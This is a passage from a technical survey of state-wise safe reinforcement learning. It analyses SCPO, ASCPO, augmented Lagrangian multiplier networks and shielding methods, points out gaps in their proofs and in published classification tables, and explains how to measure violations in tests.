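| Step | Cost | Largest cost so far, after the step | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The increments add up to 0.5, the highest cost in the episode. The agent's state must include $M_t$, because the same action can have different increments. For example, a cost of 0.4 adds 0.1 after step 3 and nothing after step 4. Zhao and colleagues call the extended model a Maximum Markov decision process.

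As a side effect of this construction, once an episode has reached a cost of 0.5, further costs up to 0.5 do not count towards the constraint. In some of SCPO's test tasks, touching a pillar has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so after the first collision the constraint does not discourage a second.

SCPO limits the expected maximum cost in a run, $J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t D_t] \le w$. This constraint is stronger than a limit on the expected cost at each step. The earlier example policy, with one unsafe step in a tenth of its runs, has an expected cost of 0.01 at each step but an expected maximum of 0.1. SCPO's constraint is weaker than the hard state-wise constraint, because this policy meets a limit of 0.1 although a tenth of its runs contain a step with a cost of 1.

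### The trust region

A learner cannot measure $J_D$ for a new policy before trying it. SCPO therefore keeps each new policy $\pi'$ close to the current one, $\pi$, for which it has data. The permitted neighbourhood is the trust region. Its size $\delta$ limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the actions have changed. Within it, SCPO requires

$$J_D(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s} \sim \bar{d}^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_D(\hat{s}, a)\big] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\ \le\ w$$

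The first term is the current policy's expected maximum. The second term estimates how much that maximum changes under the new policy. $A_D(\hat{s},a)$ is how much more the maximum will rise, on average, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $\hat{s}$ instead of following its current policy. The third term allows for error in the estimate, which uses states that the current policy visited, because the new policy may visit different ones. $H+1$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon_D$ is the largest average value of $A_D$ in any state under the new policy.

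Suppose the current expected maximum is 0.04, the limit is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.01. An update with an estimated change of −0.005 passes because the total, including the allowance, is 0.045. An update with an estimated change of +0.005 fails because the total is 0.055, although it would be within the limit without the allowance.

Zhao and colleagues prove from this that every update solving the problem exactly keeps the expected maximum within $w$. But the allowance in their formula is too small, because they define $\delta$ as a limit on the divergence summed over all steps and then use an inequality that holds for an average. Correcting this multiplies the allowance by $\sqrt{H+1}$, which is about 32 for an episode of 1,000 steps. In the example, the allowance would be 0.32, and no update with a small estimated change could pass.

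The small allowance did little visible harm in practice. In one task with a point robot and eight hazards, the true expected maximum was between 0.01 and 0.05. The estimated upper bound initially overlapped with the true value, then stayed about 0.001 above it.

The implementation also departs from the theorem in other ways. It approximates the reward and the constraint linearly and the trust region quadratically. If no update satisfies the constraint, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. A line search then shortens the step until sampled estimates meet the conditions. If the policy is already over the limit, the search accepts any step that lowers the estimated cost.

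The experiments set $w = 0$ and use non-negative costs, so only a policy that never incurs any cost can meet the theorem's condition. The updates that lead to such a policy therefore depend on the fallback rules and are not covered by the theorem.

### How SCPO performed

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on robots ranging from a simple point robot to a humanoid with 17 control variables. Each robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. They compared SCPO with Constrained Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method, FAC, SafeLayer, USL and others, and set the cost limit to zero for every method.

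Of the methods compared, only SCPO brought the average cost close to zero after convergence in the low-dimensional tasks and on two walking robots with eight and ten control variables. It did so without losing reward, and it used about as much time and graphics memory as Constrained Policy Optimization.

On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took more cautious paths around the hazards, which made its episodes longer. For example, a policy that takes 1,000 steps at an average cost of 0.01 has a total cost of 10, while one that takes 400 steps at 0.02 has a total cost of 8. A user who cares about harm per journey could reasonably prefer the second policy.

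SCPO trains a network to predict how much further the maximum will rise, and after the worst step of an episode the correct prediction is always zero. If the worst step is number 100 of 1,000, about 90% of the training examples are zeros, and the network learns to predict little else. SCPO's implementation therefore discards zeros until they are as numerous as the other examples. In a drone task with eight hazards, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the non-zero examples instead did not give promising results.

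*Learn With Imagination* (2023) adds a safety filter to SCPO during training. It also limits the "imaginary" violations that the filter prevented, to discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions. The policy is evaluated without the filter. This design aims to combine safe training with an end-to-end policy, but it reintroduces the requirement to know which actions are safe. *SCPO* (2023) is an unrelated method whose abbreviation stands for "safety critic policy optimization".

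### ASCPO: adding the variance

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, because SCPO's theory holds only in expectation, violations remain possible in use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to limit how often they happen. Their method, ASCPO, constrains the mean of the episode's maximum cost plus $k$ times its variance:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) + k\,\mathcal{V}(\pi) \le w$$

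The reasoning starts from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any random quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}[X \ge \mu + t] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

Setting $t = k\sigma^2$ gives a failure probability of at most $1/(1 + k^2\sigma^2)$. Since $\sigma^2$ differs between policies, ASCPO uses $\psi$, the smallest variance any policy can have, which gives a confidence of $1 - 1/(1 + k^2\psi)$ for every policy.

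With a mean of 0.2, a variance of 0.01 (also the minimum variance) and $k = 30$, the bound is $0.2 + 30 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ and the confidence is $1 - 1/(1 + 900 \times 0.01) = 0.9$. At least 90% of episodes then have no step with a cost above 0.5. The inequality is conservative because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For 99% confidence, the bound would have to be about 1.2, compared with about 0.43 for a normal distribution.

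The minimum variance is a weak point. The table keeps the mean at 0.2 and $k$ at 30:

| Variance, also the minimum | Bound | Confidence from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.203 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |

In the last row the maximum cost is 0.2 in every episode, so the true probability of staying within the bound is 100%, but the formula gives zero. It also gives zero in the most important case, a policy that never incurs a cost, because the variance is zero. If the agent could learn such a policy, $\psi$ is zero and the guarantee is empty for every policy. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this, because a bound of the mean plus three standard deviations has a confidence of 90% whatever the variance.

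ASCPO must also predict how much the maximum cost in an episode will vary under a policy it has not yet tried. It adds the average variance among episodes that begin in the same state to the variance between the averages of different starting states. Suppose episodes from one starting state have a maximum cost of 0 or 0.2, and those from another have 0.2 or 0.4, all equally likely. The variance within each starting state is 0.01, and the variance between the two averages, 0.1 and 0.3, is also 0.01, so the total is 0.02.

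The main theorem needs an upper bound on each part, but the published proof does not supply one. The proof derives bounds for discounted costs and then lets $\gamma$ approach 1. One term contains $(\gamma - \gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $h$ is a number of steps, and for $h \ge 2$ this grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The paper replaces it with a term proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is negative, so this part of the "upper bound" shrinks as the policy changes more. Summing the errors over a finite number of steps should give a finite, positive term, so the theorem may be repairable.

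The implementation does not rely on that term, which Zhao and colleagues found unstable to estimate. They treat one version of it as an adjustable setting, along with a factor that the theory fixes at 1. They also replace the maximum over all states with an average, because this made training more stable. An average is not an upper bound, so the practical algorithm has no confidence level that a user could quote.

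The ASCPO paper reports that the method handled state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on simulated robot-locomotion tasks, with high rewards. The results support penalising variance as a training technique. To claim that 90% of episodes are safe, a designer would still have to run the finished policy many times and count the safe episodes.

### Stabilising a network of multipliers

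The 2026 paper on augmented Lagrangian multiplier networks revisits the use of a separate multiplier for each state. FAC had already trained a network to produce these multipliers, but the FAC paper reports that training oscillated. This happens because the multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still learning to avoid a violation. It overshoots and makes the policy too cautious. As the multiplier falls, the violations return.

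A network makes this worse in two ways. Raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in similar states, including safe ones. And once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, so further training can erase the high penalty the network had learned for it.

ALaM measures safety with a function $F(x)$ that is zero or negative exactly when no violation will follow from state $x$. It adds a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}F^2$, which takes effect before the multiplier adjusts.

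The delivery robot shows why this helps. Suppose it can cut through any share $F$ of the forbidden zone, from 0 to 1, for a reward of $4 + 6F$. The ordinary penalty gives $4 + (6 - \lambda)F$, a straight line. The best choice jumps from 1 to 0 as $\lambda$ passes 6, and at exactly 6 every choice is equally good, so the policy has nowhere to settle. With the extra penalty the best choice is $(6 - \lambda)/\rho$, kept between 0 and 1. ALaM then updates the multiplier to $\max\{\lambda + \rho F, 0\}$. With $\rho = 2$:

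| Round | Multiplier | Best share of the zone | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The multiplier stops at 6, and the safe route is now the only best choice.

The second change concerns how the network learns its prices. The usual approach, gradient ascent, moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises prices where there are violations. Take a tiny network with one parameter, whose price is that parameter times the state's input. The parameter is 1. A hazardous state has input 2 and a violation of 1, and a safe state has input 1 and no violation. With $\rho$ and the step size both equal to 1, the prices change as follows:

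| | Hazardous state | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 |
| Wanted | 3 | 1 |
| After one step of gradient ascent | 4 | 2 |
| After fitting the wanted prices | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Gradient ascent overshoots in both states. ALaM computes a target Lagrange multiplier for each state, then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. A larger network could match the targets in both states. ALaM updates the multipliers only once every 200 policy updates, which gives the policy time to respond. It also raises $\rho$ while violations remain large, up to a fixed maximum.

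### What the proofs cover

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution, and that any policy the updates converge to is safe and earns the best possible reward. The proof assumes that every policy update finds the exact optimum and that the network represents the multipliers exactly.

It also assumes that $F$ is convex in the policy, so that a blend of two safe policies is safe. This fails for the car with an obstacle straight ahead, because the average of a safe left turn and a safe right turn steers the car into the obstacle. The paper calls convexity necessary for its argument and explains that the usual way of obtaining it does not extend easily to state-wise constraints.

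The theorems also require $F$ to change continuously with the policy, but the experiments define $F$ as the discounted number of future violations. This number can jump when the policy changes slightly, for example when a car that used to stop just short of a wall now touches it. The theorems explain why the method might work, but they do not certify a policy trained with it.

### Results on eight tasks

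The experiments use eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs each. The constraint is $F \le 0.1$ instead of the theory's $F \le 0$, so it allows a small risk of violation, as USL's threshold does.

ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods tested, and its training curves were smoother. The plain multiplier network and the single multiplier both oscillated strongly. Two other ways of stabilising a multiplier reduced the oscillation but often reduced reward too. On the hardest tasks, in which a robot had to press buttons among hazards, the rival methods either violated the constraint heavily or became too cautious to perform well. Replacing ALaM's regression with gradient ascent brought back some oscillation and worsened both safety and reward, which is good evidence that the regression matters.

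The learned Lagrange multipliers also make physical sense. As a robot moves faster, the multiplier rises around an obstacle, because the robot needs more room to brake, and falls inside it, because the robot leaves sooner. The plain network rated almost every state as dangerous at high speed. Even without a guarantee, such multipliers could help a designer find the states that a policy handles badly.

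The published comparison measures average cost per episode, so the highest cost at any single step is unknown. It also omits SCPO and ASCPO, so it is unclear whether using a Lagrange multiplier for each state or limiting the cost of the worst step produces the safer policy.

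## Classifying a method and where published tables disagree

To classify a new method, a reader needs to find five things in the paper that introduced it:

1. The constraint. It is in the problem formulation, often after the words "subject to". The reader should copy the whole inequality, including any expectation or probability, because an abstract may only call the method "safe".
2. The theorem. The reader should copy its conclusion and note which steps, runs and policy updates it covers.
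3. The assumptions. Some are in the theorem and others come earlier in the paper. The inputs at the top of the pseudocode are also worth reading, because the designer must have them before training starts.
4. The function that the method checks. In pseudocode this is usually the condition after "if".
5. The point at which an action or policy changes. A change between the policy's output and the environment means that the agent is hierarchical.

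Each cell of the classification should come with the passage that supports it. If there is no such passage, "not stated" is better than a blank, which could also mean that the question does not apply.

A classification should also record whether a paper proves each safety claim, measures it in experiments, or only states it as an aim, as in an abstract or problem formulation. A proof applies to systems that meet the theorem's conditions, while a measurement applies to the systems tested. The aim, the proof and the measured result can differ within one paper, as the following example shows.

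### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes a 2026 method that needs a backup policy and an invariant set, a region in which that policy can keep the system indefinitely. Each step works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A Gaussian process predicts the state after that action, and then after each of several further steps under the backup policy. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region meant to contain the true state with high probability.
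3. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the system executes the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

Suppose a pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, and the backup policy can hold it within 3 degrees. The pole's angle is predicted to be 4 to 6 degrees after the proposed action, then 2 to 5, then 0.5 to 2.5. The action passes because every range is within 12 degrees and the last is within 3. If the last range were 0 to 3.5, the backup policy would act instead.

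| Cell | Entry | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The whole run stays in the safe set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ | Definition of an ε-safe policy |
| Timing | In-training, once the model is well calibrated | Conditions of the theorem about the predictions |
| Agent | Hierarchical | Definition of the shielded policy, which switches between two controllers |
| Guarantee | Yes, probabilistic | The two theorems about the shield |
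| Assumption | Backup policy with a known invariant set; Lipschitz dynamics; well-calibrated Gaussian process; nearly Gaussian predictions | Conditions of the theorems, and a separate assumption about the backup policy |
| Evaluation | Future states predicted by a learned model | Pseudocode of the shield |
| Enforcement | Replacement by a backup policy | Last lines of the same pseudocode |

The problem formulation first requires safety under every possible disturbance, then relaxes this to safety with high probability. The table records the relaxed version because the theorems address that version.

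Listing the dynamics as "unknown" under "Assumption" would be misleading, even though the abstract describes them that way, because designing the backup policy and verifying its invariant set require sufficient knowledge of the system. For a simulated hopping robot, the paper derived the backup controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics.

The proof also needs checking. It assumes each step fails with probability at most $\epsilon_t$ and sums these probabilities using the union bound. With $\epsilon_t = 0.00001$, a run of 200 steps would be safe with probability at least 0.998. The paper gives 0.98 for its pole-balancing task, which appears to last 200 steps, so its bound seems to use $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ instead.

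A more serious problem is that the algorithm chooses the width of the ellipsoids so that one limit at one predicted step is violated with probability $\epsilon_t$, but a single check covers many limits and steps. If the pole has a limit on each side and the check covers 20 predicted steps, there are 40 ways to fail. The union bound on the failure probability is then 0.0004 for one check and 0.08 for 200 checks, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run falls from 99.8% to 92%. Dividing $\epsilon_t$ by the number of ways to fail in each check would fix this.

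The method had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten test environments. It had temporary violations earlier in training, which the paper attributes to imperfect calibration. The pseudocode also collects a batch of random experience before the shield makes its first check. The method is meant to be safe throughout learning, but the paper proves a version of this only for a calibrated model and measures it at the end of training. The "in-training" entry is therefore not reliable for someone who needs safety from the first step, unless they already have a calibrated model.

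The hopping robot shows why it helps to check which component an experiment tested. The shield intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot, and the absence of safety violations is evidence only about the backup controller.

### Shielding under temporal logic constraints

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider robots that must meet deadlines while they learn. In one of their simulations, a robot earns reward for monitoring a region but must regularly visit one of two moving chargers. They write this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when:

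$$G_{[0,210]}\,F_{[0,90]}\,(\text{Charger}_1 \vee \text{Charger}_2)$$

$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some point". For every time step from 0 to 210, the robot must visit a charger within the next 90 steps.

This constraint does not look state-wise, because no single position of the robot satisfies or breaks it. It becomes state-wise if the state includes the time left before the deadline. The method does this with a barrier function, which for one charger is

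$$b = \tau - \frac{\text{distance} + v\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $v$ is the charger's top speed, $u_{\max}$ is the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ is the strongest disturbance. The value $b$ is the time the robot can spare if the charger drives away from it at full speed.

Suppose the charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot can move at 2 metres per second against a disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second. With 40 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 50 metres, the trip takes 33.3 seconds and $b$ is 6.7 seconds. With 30 seconds left and the charger still 30 metres away, $b$ is 0 and the robot must leave at once. With several tasks, the method puts them in an order that the robot can complete on time and uses the smallest $b$.

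| Cell | Entry | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Every episode meets its deadlines; state-wise once the state includes time left | Problem formulation; definition of the barrier function |
| Timing | In-training, as an aim | Requirement that every episode in the learning process satisfy the specification |
| Agent | Hierarchical | Equation that adds a correction to the learner's action |
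| Guarantee | No for the original deadlines; a limit on lateness | The only theorem |
| Assumption | The robot moves at the commanded velocity plus a bounded disturbance; known speed limits for the targets; a feasible start | Equations of motion; definition of the feasible states |
| Evaluation | Known energy function | Definition of the barrier function |
| Enforcement | Action optimisation | Quadratic programme that finds the smallest correction |

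The paper describes its approach as model-free, which is true of the learner. But the correcting layer uses a very simple model in which the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car could not do.

The method has a "no" under "Guarantee" because its quadratic programme includes a slack variable $\epsilon$, which relaxes the barrier condition when the robot's speed limit makes it impossible to meet. By the theorem, $b$ never falls below $-\epsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a controller setting. Yüksel and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how late the robot can be. If the largest slack in a run is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is 4 time steps. But the solver sets the slack during the run, so the limit isn't known in advance.

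The printed proof also leaves out the disturbance. The quadratic programme uses the commanded velocity to calculate how $b$ changes, but the real velocity includes a disturbance of up to $d_{\max}$. This can lower the bound by a further $d_{\max}/\big(\gamma(u_{\max}-d_{\max})\big)$, which for the robot above is a third of a second if $\gamma$ is 1.

During training, the satisfaction rate was 99.56% for the charging task and 95.2% for a harder specification with two extra targets. Yüksel and colleagues explain that the failures were mostly late arrivals. Late arrival may be acceptable if the robot reaches its charger with some battery left, but it would be wrong to classify the stated aim as a guarantee.

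### Three surveys of the same methods

Published tables often differ because their columns classify methods by different properties. The table in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* has separate entries for timing and for whether a guarantee exists. Wachi and colleagues combine the two in their 2024 survey of constraint formulations, where a table shows whether safety is guaranteed during training, after convergence, both or neither. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by the strength of the assurance, then sort those with hard guarantees by how they change an action.

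| Method | *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Wachi and colleagues | Krasowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Asymptotic, no guarantee | No guarantee | Not classified |
| Recovery RL | In-training, no guarantee | No guarantee | Probabilistic |
| SafeLayer | In-training, no guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Probabilistic |
| RL-CBF | Asymptotic, guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Hard |
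| HJB | In-training, guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Hard |
| Stability | In-training, guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Probabilistic |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | In-training, guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Not classified |
| SNO-MDP | In-training, guarantee | Guaranteed during and after training | Not classified |
| RTS | In-training, guarantee | Not included | Hard |

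Eight methods appear in both of the first two surveys. For all but SafeLayer, the surveys agree on whether a guarantee exists. They also disagree about when RL-CBF is safe.

### Disagreements about definitions

SafeLayer's three entries differ mainly because they reflect different ideas of what counts as a guarantee. A reader could write "yes" by accepting the conditions that make the method's correction exact, such as linear costs, but would write "no" if the guarantee had to hold on the real system, because the method does not bound the linear model's error.

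The 2023 survey is inconsistent on this point. It gives MIND a "yes", assuming a perfect learned model, but gives SafeLayer a "no", assuming linear costs. A better entry for SafeLayer is "no theorem for the real system", with the conditions listed beside it. "Probabilistic" fits worst, since SafeLayer predicts a single value and gives no probability that the prediction is right.

Recovery RL is difficult to classify because of how "in-training" is defined. For this method the term can only describe an aim, since *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* itself expects violations. The entry should therefore be "in-training as an aim, no guarantee".

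Krasowski and colleagues list Recovery RL under probabilistic guarantees because its critic estimates the probability that an action is unsafe. A guarantee would also require a theorem showing that the estimate is accurate enough, and Wachi and colleagues do not credit the method with such a result.

A similar difference in wording affects the methods that do have theorems. Wachi and colleagues list "Stability" under a constraint that must hold with probability 1, although its safety result holds only with high probability. The constraint's probability is the share of runs that are safe, while the theorem's is the probability that the learned model's error bands are right. If the bands are right, every run is safe, but otherwise every run might be unsafe. A theorem with 95% confidence therefore does not imply that 5% of runs fail.

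The "hard" label is also conditional for RL-CBF. Krasowski and colleagues say that they include some methods that were designed for unbounded disturbances and would be provably safe only if the disturbances were bounded. The 2023 survey describes the guarantees of RL-CBF and UAISSA as probabilistic in its discussion, but its table gives both the same "yes" as ISSA. "Probabilistic" is the more informative entry for RL-CBF because the method relies on a Gaussian process.

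### Entries that look like misreadings

The 2023 table probably gives the wrong timing for RL-CBF. The survey's own text describes the method as limiting which policies the learner can explore. It also gives control barrier functions as the typical way to keep every policy in training inside a safe subset, which is how the survey defines in-training safety.

In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) likewise describe RL-CBF as enforcing limits during learning, and Yüksel and colleagues cite it as an example of a hard constraint during learning.

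The survey lists HJB and "Stability" as in-training, and both learn with Gaussian processes, as RL-CBF does. By the same standard, RL-CBF should be in-training with a probabilistic guarantee. "Asymptotic" could be defended because the Gaussian process has little data at first, so the guarantee may only become useful later, but that reasoning would also apply to HJB and "Stability".

CSC and LPG may not belong in the table at all. Both check every action, but the constraint they enforce is a budget on total cost. The survey traces CSC to Constrained Policy Optimization and LPG to a method for cumulative constraints, and Wachi and colleagues place CSC under expected total cost.

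The survey may have made the difference harder to see by using $w$ both for the limit on the cost of one transition and for the threshold on a critic's estimate of future cost. As with USL, checking the critic's estimate at every step does not guarantee that each step's cost stays within the state-wise limit, because even a perfect critic can accept an action that has some chance of exceeding it.

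Classifying LPG as state-wise misreads its constraint. CSC comes closer to qualifying. If a failure ends the episode, each episode can have at most one, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of an unsafe episode. If the permitted probability were zero, the constraint would be state-wise for practical purposes. But CSC normally permits a positive probability, so it still doesn't qualify as state-wise.

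The same confusion appears in newer work. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Constrained Policy Optimization beside SafeLayer and RL-CBF in a passage about torque limits that must hold at every step, even though Constrained Policy Optimization constrains the expected total.

The "black-box dynamics" entries for SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP misidentify what is unknown. Both methods require the outcome of each move to be known in advance. SafeExpOpt-MDP needs this to check whether a rover can reach a cell and return from it before the rover goes there. The recovery-based shielding paper also criticises such methods for often assuming known deterministic dynamics.

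A designer could use a black-box simulator to record the result of every move in every cell, but the agent would still start out knowing where each move leads. A correct entry for both methods is "known transitions, unknown safety values", followed by the requirements of a safe start and safety values that vary smoothly.

SafeExpOpt-MDP also appears in the wrong timing category in Yüksel et al., who cite it, together with Constrained Policy Optimization, as achieving a safe policy by the end of learning. SafeExpOpt-MDP in fact certifies each cell before the agent enters it, and both surveys that classify it list it correctly.

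### Enforcement labels that overlap

The 2023 table lists ISSA as enforcing its constraint by action sampling and UAISSA by action optimisation. But according to the survey's text, both solve the same projection problem, with ISSA using a simulator to predict the next state and UAISSA using a learned model.

ISSA could be labelled "optimisation" for its objective or "sampling" for its search, which tries random directions and tests candidates along them. If action optimisation is defined as solving for a safe action close to the proposal, ISSA belongs in that category. In the survey's description, CSC has no such objective and redraws actions until one passes. Describing ISSA as "projection, solved approximately by a sampled search" avoids the ambiguity.

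Several other entries fit badly because the 2023 table has no labels for replacement and masking:

| Method | Label in the 2023 table | What the method does | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJB | Action optimisation | Hands control to the action that best protects the system, however far it is from the proposal | Replacement |
| RTS | Trajectory sampling | Looks for another safe plan, or finishes the previous one | Replacement of a plan |
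| Recovery RL | Policy optimisation | Executes the recovery policy's action instead | Replacement |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP | Action sampling | Choose only among certified cells | Masking |

Krasowski and colleagues also classify HJB and RTS as action replacement. Recovery RL changes an action after the task policy proposes it and before the robot executes it, so its classification is clear from the fifth item in the procedure, although "policy optimisation" does describe how the recovery policy learns. The masking label for the two grid methods is an inference from the fact that their planners never propose a cell outside the certified set.

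These corrections matter because a projected action is usually close to the learner's original action, while a replacement may be full braking. A user who sees HJB classified as "action optimisation" could therefore expect much smaller interventions than the method makes.

### SCPO and ASCPO

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists guarantees for end-to-end methods after convergence as an open problem, and suggests extending the derivation behind Constrained Policy Optimization to state-wise costs. SCPO does this, and ASCPO builds on it. Neither is among the 18 methods in the table, but the same questions apply to both.

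| Cell | SCPO | ASCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Expected highest cost in an episode | Mean plus a multiple of the variance of that highest cost |
| Timing | Asymptotic in practice | Asymptotic in practice |
| Agent | End-to-end | End-to-end |
| Guarantee of state-wise safety | No; the theorem concerns an average | No; the theorem concerns a probability, and its proof has a gap |
| Assumption | Each update solves its problem exactly, with a large enough allowance for error | The same kind of exact update, and a positive minimum variance for the confidence level to mean anything |
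| Evaluation | Learned estimate of how much the highest cost will still rise | The same, plus estimates of variance |
| Enforcement | Policy optimisation | Policy optimisation |

The survey by Wachi and colleagues classifies SCPO as a method that limits the expected cost at each step and is safe after convergence. SCPO actually limits the expected maximum cost in an episode, which is a stronger constraint.

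The timing entry also requires a choice between "during training" and "after convergence". SCPO's theorem applies to every update, which suggests safety during training, but it covers only an average. The implementation can start with a policy that violates the constraint and relies on recovery steps to improve it, so "after convergence" describes the algorithm that researchers run better than the theorem does. Safety after convergence remains an aim supported by experiments, since the theorem does not prove that the algorithm converges to a policy without violations.

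A careful entry for ASCPO would be "probabilistic guarantee intended, not proved for the algorithm tested", because there are gaps in its proof and implementation. The easiest mistake is to write only "probabilistic guarantee".

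## Testing safety and reward across the classes

The classification describes how a method works. Researchers have to run methods from several classes on the same tasks to find out whether it also predicts how safe a method is and how much reward it earns.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to report | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Unsafe steps divided by all training steps | Leaving out warm-up, data collection or the training of a fallback policy |
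| Violations of the final policy | Share of test episodes with at least one violation | Omitting the number of episodes |
| Largest single cost | Highest cost at any step, next to the limit $w$ | Reporting only an average |
| Interventions | Share of steps at which the safety layer changed the action, and by how much | Crediting the policy with safety that came from the layer |
| Reward | Reward earned with the same safety layer that the final system will use | Removing the layer for the test but not in use |
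| Computing time | The slowest decision as well as the average | Reporting only the average |

Many papers report average cost per episode instead of the first three. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per step, and researchers run three policies for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each:

| Costs under the policy | Average cost per episode | Unsafe episodes | Largest single cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at one step of every episode | 1 | 100% | 1 |
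| 1 at 100 steps of a single episode | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.001 at every step | 1 | 0% | 0.001 |

Only the third policy is state-wise safe, but all three have the same average. Dividing by the number of steps does not distinguish them either, because each has a cost rate of 0.1%.

### No violations in 1,000 episodes

A test without violations does not show that the true rate is zero. If an episode contains a violation with probability $p$, then $n$ independent episodes are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

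$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes, all safe | Highest violation rate still consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

After 1,000 safe episodes, the policy could still fail in about one of every 334 episodes (0.30%). A single violation in those episodes would raise this upper bound on the failure rate to 0.47%.

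The calculation should count episodes, not steps, because the steps within an episode are rarely independent.

Testing one policy many times also reveals little about the next policy the same method would produce. Most of the comparisons below repeat training five or ten times. If all five resulting policies were perfectly safe, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe policy. If all ten were perfectly safe, up to 26% could.

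*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports a safety probability of 1.000 with a standard error of 0.00 over five runs. Any test without failures has a standard error of zero, however small the test, so the zero does not show that the estimate is precise. Confirming the theorem's bound of 0.98 by testing alone would take 149 safe episodes in a row.

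### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of enforcement mechanisms, because all of their protected agents used the same set of safe states, computed from a model with bounded disturbances. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They combined each mechanism with five learning algorithms, three for continuous actions and two for discrete ones, and trained each combination ten times.

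None of the protected agents violated the constraint, but the unprotected agents did, even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Replacement also changed the agent's actions less often than projection did.

The intervention rate that Krasowski and colleagues report for masking is the average size of the safe action set, relative to its size when the system is balanced. A high value means that the agent had more freedom, so this rate is not comparable with the rates for replacement and projection, which are the share of actions changed.

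Projection probably did worse because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can reduce them further. Tiny numerical errors also left some of the optimisation problems without a solution, so projection needed a failsafe controller. Masking performed well on the pendulum, but its results on the quadrotor were mixed. Continuous masking suits safe sets that are close to a box, with a separate range for each control variable.

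The results also depended on what the learner stored. Adding a constant penalty whenever the check changed an action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the protected agents earned more than the average unprotected one. Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this harm arises because a replacement is often an action the policy would hardly ever choose, which is a problem for algorithms that assume the data come from the current policy. The benefit for projection is evidence against the idea that USL loses reward because it stores corrected actions.

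Two low-dimensional tasks cannot establish a general ranking, and the smaller studies that Krasowski and colleagues cite have mixed results. In a driving study by Brosowsky and colleagues, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In another, by Wang, masking reached the goal less often than projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. For replacement, Ceusters and colleagues found that a failsafe controller did better than random safe actions in a power system.

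### Model-free methods on six tasks

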